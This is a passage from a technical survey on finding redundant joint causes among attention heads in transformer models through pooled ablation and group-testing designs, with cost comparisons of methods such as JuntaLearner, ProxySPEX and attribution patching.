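A researcher can test every combination of a few components. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) did this for eight triples of internal features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. Each triple takes seven ablations: three singles, three pairs and the triple itself. The joint effect of three features from the same biological pathway averaged 59 percent of the sum of their separate effects. This suggests that the features have overlapping effects rather than acting as backups for each other, but the procedure would also reveal any combination in which adding an ablation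 restores a behavior.

The simplest remedy is to leave known opposing heads running in every test. Any breaking set found among the other heads is then also a breaking set of the full model. The search will miss breaking sets that include an opposing head, which may matter for a head like 10.7 that helps the behavior once other heads are removed.

### General damage

General damage is compatible with monotonicity, but it adds very many large breaking sets that have nothing to do with how the model produces the behavior. Suppose that ablating any 60 of the 144 heads ruins GPT-2 small, and that the joint cause of interest is {23, 71, 125}. The prefix search finds that ablating heads 1 to 60 is enough to break the behavior, although this pool contains only one of the three heads. It keeps head 60, then 59, then 58, and eventually returns all 60 heads. The strike-out method also fails, because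 its pools of 72 heads all test positive and so it can't rule out any heads.

How many heads a model can lose varies greatly between studies. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) set heads to zero in order of their estimated contribution to the prediction. In the table, ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer matches a reference text.

| Task and model | Components ablated | Result |
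|---|---|---|
| Completing string literals, 3B model | 100 or 200 high-ranking heads | Accuracy collapses |
| Predicting the end of a line, 3B model | 200 or 400 high-ranking heads | Accuracy collapses |
| The same two tasks, 7B model | About 200 and 400 high-ranking heads | Accuracy collapses |
| Retrieving a fact from a long text, several models | Up to 50 random heads | ROUGE-L stays near its normal level |
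| Copying a repeated passage, Pythia-2.8B | 443 heads outside the copying group | 2.9 percent of the improvement disappears |
| John and Mary, GPT-2 small | All heads outside a 26-head circuit | The score falls by 13 percent |
| John and Mary, GPT-2 small | All MLP layers after the first | The model can't do the task |

The first three rows probably overstate the damage from random pools, because the heads weren't chosen at random. The same study found that zeroing only a few heads could increase the number of correct predictions, so performance can rise before it collapses as more heads are zeroed.

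The retrieval result comes from *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), and the last two rows come from Wang and colleagues. They used mean ablation and left the MLP layers intact when testing the circuit. The number of heads a model can lose therefore depends on the task, which heads are ablated and what values replace their outputs.

A researcher has to measure the cap on pool size for each experiment. One way is to ablate random pools of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 heads and use the largest size at which almost all of them test negative. Random pools sometimes contain a real joint cause, but with three responsible pairs, only about 2 percent of pools of 12 do.

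### Control behaviors and control pools

A control behavior is a second task that the model performs well and that shouldn't depend on the joint cause. In the experiments by Lietzow and colleagues, for example, the target was the remembered color of an object and the control was its color in the picture. The researcher measures both under the same ablation:

- If the target survives, the test is negative.
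- If the target disappears and the control survives, the test is positive.
- If both disappear, the test is inconclusive.

Recording the last outcome as negative would be a mistake, because a negative result rules out every set in the pool, and a badly damaged pool may well contain a real joint cause. Repeating the test doesn't help, so the researcher has to test smaller parts of the pool.

The control task must not share too many components with the target task, because removing a real cause shared by both would look like general damage. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that the negative head from the John and Mary task has a similar but weaker role in questions about colored objects, so those questions would be a poor control for that task. The two tasks should also be about equally robust. If the control starts with a much smaller margin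 than the target, mild damage removes the control behavior first, and specific losses look general. If the control starts with a much larger margin, it survives damage that removes the target behavior, and general damage looks specific.

Control pools test different heads on the same task. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) studied five heads that suppress a model's original answer when a question contains a negation. Restoring their outputs moved the model's preference 21.4 percent of the way back to the original answer. Random sets with the same number of heads per layer moved it 2.1 percent on average. In Gemma 3-4B, the figures were 29.5 and 12.0 percent, so the shift from random heads was about two-fifths as large. Without the random sets, a reader would have attributed the full 29.5 percent to the selected heads.

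### What a cap on pool size costs

Suppose the cap is 12 heads. To rule out every joint cause of size r, each set of r heads must lie inside at least one pool. A pool of g heads contains C(g,r) such sets, so the number of pools is at least

C(n,r) / C(g,r).

For pairs among 144 heads this is 10,296 / 66 = 156 pools, and for triples it is 487,344 / 220, or 2,216 after rounding up. Adaptive testing can't reduce these numbers, because if there is no joint cause of size r or smaller, every test is negative and rules out only the sets inside its pool.

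| Largest pool | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 heads | 156 | 2,216 | 34,705 |
| 24 heads | 38 | 241 | 1,617 |
| 48 heads | 10 | 29 | 89 |
| 72 heads | 5 | 9 | 17 |

Halving the maximum pool size multiplies the number of pools needed to find a joint cause of r components by at least 2^r. A joint cause with more components than the maximum pool size cannot be found.

These are lower bounds, but for pairs a simple design comes close. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its heads form a 12 × 12 grid. Let x be the layer and y the position within the layer, both numbered from 0 to 11. The pools are:

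- the 12 rows and 12 columns of the grid
- for every m from 1 to 12 and every b from 0 to 12, the heads for which y is the remainder of mx + b after division by 13

This gives 180 pools of 11 or 12 heads, and every pair of heads is in exactly one pool. Two heads in different rows and columns determine m and b uniquely because 13 is prime. Ablating a whole layer may be especially damaging, so placing the heads in the grid at random is safer.

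If three pairs are responsible and lie in different pools, three of the 180 tests are positive. A prefix search inside each positive pool takes at most 10 more tests, for a total of at most 210. With purely random pools of 12, the strike-out design needs about 2,200 tests.

For triples, the researcher can choose pools one at a time so that each covers as many new triples as possible. At every step, some pool covers at least the average number of remaining triples, so this method needs at most about 14,200 pools to cover them all. The minimum is between 2,216 and that number. Testing for single causes takes only 12 pools of 12, which together cover every head.

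### Shortlists, milder ablations and restored components

Shortlisting reduces n while leaving the cap on pool size unchanged. With 24 candidate heads, the researcher can form four groups of six and ablate every two groups together, which covers all pairs in six tests. To cover all triples, the researcher can form six groups of four and ablate every three groups together, which takes 20 tests. If ablating all 24 heads at once doesn't cause general damage, that single test shows whether the shortlist contains any breaking set.

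The risk lies in choosing the candidates, because rankings from the intact model miss dormant backups. McDougall and colleagues warn that attribution methods, which estimate each component's contribution to the output, may also overlook negative heads. Leaving negative heads off the shortlist does little harm to the search itself, because they keep running and so can't restore the behavior by being disabled in a pool.

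Choosing heads by the size of their contribution to the answer is also unreliable. *Logit-Contribution Scoring* compared heads whose contribution comes from the passage containing the answer with heads whose equally large contribution comes from elsewhere in the text. Ablating the top 50 heads of the first kind brought the retrieval score close to zero in most models, while ablating 50 of the second kind did no more damage than ablating random heads. Adding some random heads to a shortlist, and swapping in new ones between searches, gives some chance of finding relevant heads that the ranking missed.

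A milder ablation can raise the limit on pool size. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they replaced each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar but remove the information about which name appears twice. Their circuit makes up only 1.1 percent of all combinations of head and token position, yet the model kept 87 percent of its score when they ablated everything else in the attention layers. So ablating a pool of more than a hundred heads does not always ruin the model's performance. But mean ablation leaves in place any information that is the same across the reference sentences, so a head that supplies such information looks irrelevant even if the behavior needs that head.

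The remaining heads may also behave differently than they do in the full model, even if the score after a large ablation is good. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the scores. The scores were similar for random subsets, but a targeted search found subsets for which they differed by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original score. Ablating a joint cause that was found with most of the model ablated may therefore not break the behavior in the intact model.

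The third option is to start from an ordinary run of the model on a different prompt and restore small pools, as in the negation study. This requires no large ablation. Like denoising in general, it finds substitutes one at a time but can miss components that the behavior needs together. Any set it finds still needs to be tested by ablation in the intact model.

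## Pooled ablation in practice, compared with other methods

Several studies have ablated pools of components in real models, but few did so to find joint causes. Most used the pools to estimate what each component does on its own, to predict the effects of untested pools, or to rank components by importance.

### Random subsets, blocks and hierarchies

A sweep over single components becomes impractical when each neuron counts separately at every token position. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion such neurons, each needing its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for faster ways to find the components with the largest effects. They used resample ablation on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Three of their methods ablate pools:

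- **Subsampling** puts each component in a pool with a small probability p, which was 0.01 or 0.03. It estimates a component's effect as the average effect of the pools that contain it minus the average effect of the pools that don't.
- **Blocks** shuffles the components into fixed pools of 2 to 250 and ablates each pool once. It then tests the members of the most damaging pool one at a time, moves on to the next pool, and so on.
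- **Hierarchical** starts with large blocks and splits the most damaging one into three, repeating this until it reaches single components.

All three rely on the effect of a pool being roughly the sum of its members' effects. Kramár and colleagues calculated what subsampling returns on average when pairs of components interact:

own effect + p × (sum of the component's interactions with all others).

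The second term is the part that matters in a search for joint causes, but it is an error for Kramár and colleagues, who wanted single effects. Suppose that ablating head A or head B alone does nothing, but ablating both lowers the score by 2. With p = 0.03, the estimate for each head is only 0.06, and about one pool in 1,100 contains both heads. If the same drop requires ablating three heads, the estimate for each is about 0.002. A larger p would make joint causes easier to detect, but Kramár and colleagues found that larger values did worse at finding single effects.

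Like a simple halving search, the hierarchical method can miss a joint cause if a split separates A and B.

The main alternative was attribution patching, which uses gradients. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the derivative of the score with respect to every activation at once. Multiplying each derivative by the change that resample ablation would make to that activation gives an estimate of each component's effect on the score. The researcher then ablates the components with the highest estimates to confirm their effects. All the pooled methods needed fewer passes than testing components in random order, but attribution patching did better than any of them. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text.

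The target here was the effect of each component alone, so this result doesn't show that gradients are better at finding joint causes. A dormant backup has zero effect alone, and its gradient in the intact model can be zero too.

Pooled ablation was still useful for checking the gradient estimates. Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 components with the highest estimates and ablated random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they used a t-test to compare the pools with and without it, which gave an upper limit on its effect at a chosen confidence level. The largest of these limits bounds the individual effect of any component the gradients missed. Over a set of prompts, this took far fewer passes than confirming the top 1,024 components on every prompt. But the test assumes that effects are additive, and a low limit doesn't rule out joint causes.

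### Random masks and boosted trees

*ProxySPEX* uses random pools to build a model of joint effects:

1. Ablate random pools that include each head with probability 1/2, and record the score for each pool.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the scores. Each decision tree predicts the score through a series of questions such as "Is head 5 ablated?", and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
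3. Convert the trees into a Fourier expansion, the form that SPEX also uses.
4. Keep the largest coefficients, and re-estimate them by regression if this improves the predictions.

The experiment on attention heads scored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by its accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. The researchers studied the first three layers, three middle layers and the last three layers separately, with 96 heads in each group. They set the ablated heads to zero and scaled up the remaining heads' output to compensate. Each pool took about 1.7 seconds on one H100 GPU, so the 5,000 pools for each group took about 2.5 hours.

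They then used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning. For comparison, they also chose heads with a linear fit, which gives each head one fixed effect, and by taking the best of 5,000 random sets. On the other 111 questions, the models pruned with *ProxySPEX* were more accurate than both alternatives at every level. This suggests that interactions between heads help predict the effect of large ablations. However, with 111 questions the standard error of an accuracy can be almost 5 percentage points, so a small advantage could be due to chance. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in the deeper layers.

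The range of pool sizes is a problem for finding joint causes. Nearly every pool ablated between 33 and 63 of the 96 heads, so the fitted model has to extrapolate to predict the effect of ablating only two or three. Treating groups of layers separately also misses heads in distant layers that substitute for each other. *ProxySPEX* used at most about 8n log₂ n pools in its other experiments. At that limit, testing all 1,024 heads together would take about 82,000 pools, or 39 hours if each pool took as long as before.

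The method also assumes that strong interactions among many components come with strong interactions among fewer of them. Each split in a tree tests only one head, so the tree finds a large set only if the smaller sets inside it already improve the prediction. *ProxySPEX* tested this assumption on words and image patches. Removing one member from one of the strongest interactions left another of the strongest interactions more than 80 percent of the time on average. Boosted trees performed poorly in a simulation where sets of five had nonzero Fourier coefficients but their subsets did not.

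A pure joint cause differs somewhat from that simulation. If a loss occurs only when all r heads are ablated, every subset of those heads, including each single head, has a Fourier coefficient of the same size. For a pair, ablating one head lowers the average score by half of the joint loss, because half of the pools also ablate the other. The trees should therefore be able to find pairs. But each additional head halves this drop. With five heads, it is one-sixteenth of the joint loss, and about 156 of the 5,000 pools ablate all five. With ten heads, it is 1/512, and only about five pools ablate all ten. Large conjunctions can therefore go undetected even though they satisfy the assumption.

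### Learning which sets to ablate

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, use training to concentrate the tests on promising pools. Their method, JuntaLearner, gives each head an adjustable number that determines how likely it is to join a pool. All the numbers start equal, and each training step works as follows:

1. Add random noise to every head's number and select the k heads with the highest totals. Draw several pools in this way.
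2. Apply resample ablation to each pool, using the same prompts for all of them, and measure how far the logit difference falls.
3. Use a backward pass to estimate how each head's inclusion affects the loss, and raise the numbers of heads that increase it.
4. Reduce k once the leading heads have settled, or when the steps allotted to that pool size run out.

The standard pool sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads; 150, 67, 33, 8 and 1 for Qwen3-1.7B, which has 448; and 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024. A large pool can contain a primary head and its backups, and smaller pools help separate the heads that matter from the rest. The method then rescales and caps the gradients recorded during training, so that a few extreme steps don't dominate the ranking, and uses them to rank the heads.

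These gradients come from a model with a pool already ablated, so they can detect a dormant backup. In the earlier example where the output is q + (1 − q)·b, the derivative with respect to the backup b rises from 0 to 1 once the pool includes the primary set.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the rankings on five tasks in each of the three models. The tasks were completing the John and Mary sentence, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, copying repeated words, and remembering which object is in which box. They measured three things:

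- **Removal** is the loss from ablating the top-ranked heads, as a share of the loss from ablating all heads.
- **Specific removal** subtracts the average damage that the same ablation does to other tasks.
- **Preservation** is the share of performance that remains when the researcher ablates everything except the top-ranked heads.

Each score is an average over many set sizes that gives small sets more weight, and 1 is the best possible result.

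| Ranking method | Removal | Specific removal | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Ablating each head alone | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Edge attribution patching (gradients) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is at most 0.01 better than ablating heads one at a time. The larger advantage in the top row comes partly from choosing the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each task and model. Starting with large pools and shrinking them improved all three scores in every model, compared with training on single heads throughout, but each estimated improvement was less than one standard deviation of its uncertainty. This is weak evidence that sets matter, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider it the clearest sign that they do.

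Whether JuntaLearner is faster than ablating heads one at a time depends on the size of the model. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for ablating each of the 1,024 heads alone. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than single-head ablation, which took seconds to minutes. The number of passes JuntaLearner needs depends on the number of training steps, pools and prompts, but not on the number of heads.

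The best ranking for finding components whose removal breaks a behavior isn't necessarily the best for finding components sufficient to preserve it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested Matryoshka Attribution, a method trained by ablating everything outside the chosen set. It was better than JuntaLearner with standard settings at preserving the behavior in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, while JuntaLearner was better at removal in 12.

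*Causal Head Gating* (2025), another learned method, gives more direct evidence of substitutes. Nam et al. trained a soft gate for each head in Llama 3 models and labeled heads as helpful, harmful or irrelevant to a task. They found that several small groups of heads were each sufficient for the same task, and that a head's role depended on which others were active. If the test is monotone and no head belongs to all of these groups, ablating a single head can't break the behavior, so every minimal breaking set is a joint cause.

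### Holding later heads fixed

JuntaLearner has an option called witness pinning, which keeps selected later heads at their values from the intact run so that they can't compensate for an ablation. The idea comes from the philosophy of causation. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. The bottle would still have broken without her throw, because Billy's rock would have hit it. But Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

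In the John and Mary circuit, pinning changes which heads look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the primary heads scored 0.14 and the backup heads 0.74 under ordinary resample ablation. When they averaged over different choices of pinned heads, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

Pinning doesn't find the joint cause, however. With the backups pinned, ablating the primaries alone may remove the behavior, but in the ordinary model the backups would still take over. Pinning is therefore more useful for identifying primary heads, which conditional co-ablation needs before it can look for their backups.

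Pinning also didn't improve the rankings consistently. Pinning every available later head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved specific removal but lowered the other two scores. It is off in the standard settings for all three models. One likely reason for the lower scores is that the evaluation ablates heads without pinning any others. A ranking trained with the backup heads pinned may leave them out, but the evaluation can't fully remove the behavior without ablating them.

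Kramár and colleagues had used a similar idea to improve attribution patching. They blocked the gradient through one later layer at a time, which is equivalent to holding that layer's output at its clean value. This recovered some components whose direct effects had nearly cancelled their effects through later layers.

### Groups proposed by co-activation

A researcher can also choose a group from its activity in the intact model and then ablate the whole group. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, mentions early work that clustered neurons with correlated activations before ablating them. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, applied a similar approach to heads:

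1. On 2,000 examples, record the highest attention weight that each head gives to any token, as a measure of how focused the head is.
2. Mark each head as focused on an example if this weight is above the head's own median.
3. Estimate how strongly each pair of heads is linked after accounting for all the others, and cluster the heads that have strong links.
4. Zero-ablate one cluster and compare the damage with that from five random sets of the same size.

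The table shows the change in prediction error (cross-entropy loss), so a positive number means damage.

| Model and text | Heads in the cluster | Cluster ablated | Random sets ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial repeated sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial repeated sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
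| OLMoE-1B-7B, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

The clearest result is for OLMo 1B on natural text, where ablating ten heads lowered accuracy from 27.8 to 10.4 percent. In Pythia 1B, the error on natural text barely changed, but accuracy fell from 27.9 to 21.1 percent and the right token's logit fell by 3. The choice of score can therefore determine whether a pool counts as positive. The first row is less convincing than it looks, because OLMo predicted the right token on only 1 percent of those examples before the ablation.

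OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only some of its MLP blocks. Xu found almost no structure when clustering over all the natural-text examples. After grouping the examples by which blocks they used, Xu found a statistically clear cluster in one group. But ablating the cluster's heads reduced the error on that group, and reduced it even more on the other examples. Heads can be active together without contributing to the behavior, so each proposed set of heads needs an ablation test.

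The procedure takes about eight forward passes per example, regardless of the number of heads. One pass records the attention weights, one measures the intact model, one ablates the cluster, and five ablate the random sets. It needs so few passes because Xu tests the cluster only as a whole. As a result, it doesn't show whether the heads are a joint cause or whether one is indispensable and the others are irrelevant. Leaving each of the ten heads out of the ablation in turn would take ten more tests and show which heads the damage depends on. Xu also used known head functions to select the cluster, so the method may work less well on a model whose heads nobody has classified.

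Co-activation with known primary heads may still be a good way to propose backups, as the earlier results for GPT-2 small suggest.

### Searching for a set that changes the prediction

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) provides the closest practical counterpart to the prefix search. It looked for the shortest prefix of an ordered set of components whose removal changes the model's prediction. Binary search assumes monotonicity, meaning that if removing one prefix changes the prediction, removing any longer prefix does too. This assumption failed for 11 to 28 percent of predictions because the original prediction could return after a larger ablation, which the study attributes to self-repair. The median result over all predictions didn't reveal these failures.

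On such a prediction, binary search still finds a place where adding one component turns a negative test positive, but a shorter prefix may also work. The final check of the full prefix search, which leaves out each member in turn, is therefore important in practice. The failure rate applies to individual predictions and could be lower or higher for scores averaged over many prompts.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* is probably the closest work on language models to quantitative group testing. Compressed sensing recovers a few important values from a small number of combined measurements, and its standard form assumes effects add up. The study found that disabling five of more than a thousand heads can make a model's mathematical performance collapse while its general knowledge and fluency stay intact. Those five heads are a breaking set for mathematics,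 though not necessarily a minimal one.

No published study appears to have applied a threshold or complex group testing design to the components of a trained model.

### Costs and guarantees

The next table compares the methods for a model with 1,024 heads and a test set of 100 prompts. The costs are calculated from each method's procedure, except for JuntaLearner's time, which was measured.

| Method | Approximate cost | What it returns | Guarantee |
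|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone | 102,400 forward passes | Single effects | Exact on the prompts tested |
| Attribution patching | 200 forward and 100 backward passes | A ranking by estimated single effect | None |
| Subsampling | One forward pass per random pool | Estimated single effects | A statistical limit on missed single effects, if effects add up |
| ProxySPEX | 8.2 million forward passes, at 82,000 pools | A model of joint effects | None, but new pools can test its predictions |
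| JuntaLearner | About one-sixth of the time for ablating each head alone | A ranking based on sets | None |
| Co-activation and ablation | 800 forward passes | One tested group | More damage than random groups, if it passes |
| Conditional co-ablation | About 205,000 forward passes | A ranking of likely backups | None |
| Testing every subset of 12 chosen heads | 409,600 forward passes | All minimal breaking sets among the 12 | Complete within that group |
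| Prefix search for three heads | At most 3,400 forward passes | One minimal breaking set | Minimal if the test is monotone and every outcome is correct |

Sparse Möbius methods also return a model of joint effects, and their cost depends on how many interactions the behavior involves.

The prefix search needs few tests because it returns only one set. Finding three heads among 1,024 takes at most 34 tests. If each test took as long as testing one head did in the 97-minute sweep of Llama-3.1-8B, the search would take about three minutes, or half an hour with nine repeats of every test. But its first test after the initial check ablates 512 heads at once, which could easily break the model through general damage.

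Ranking the heads first can make these pools smaller. If a researcher takes the top 24 heads from JuntaLearner and ablating all of them breaks the behavior, a prefix search finds a minimal set of three heads in at most 19 tests, with no pool larger than 24. The search misses joint causes that include a head outside the top 24.
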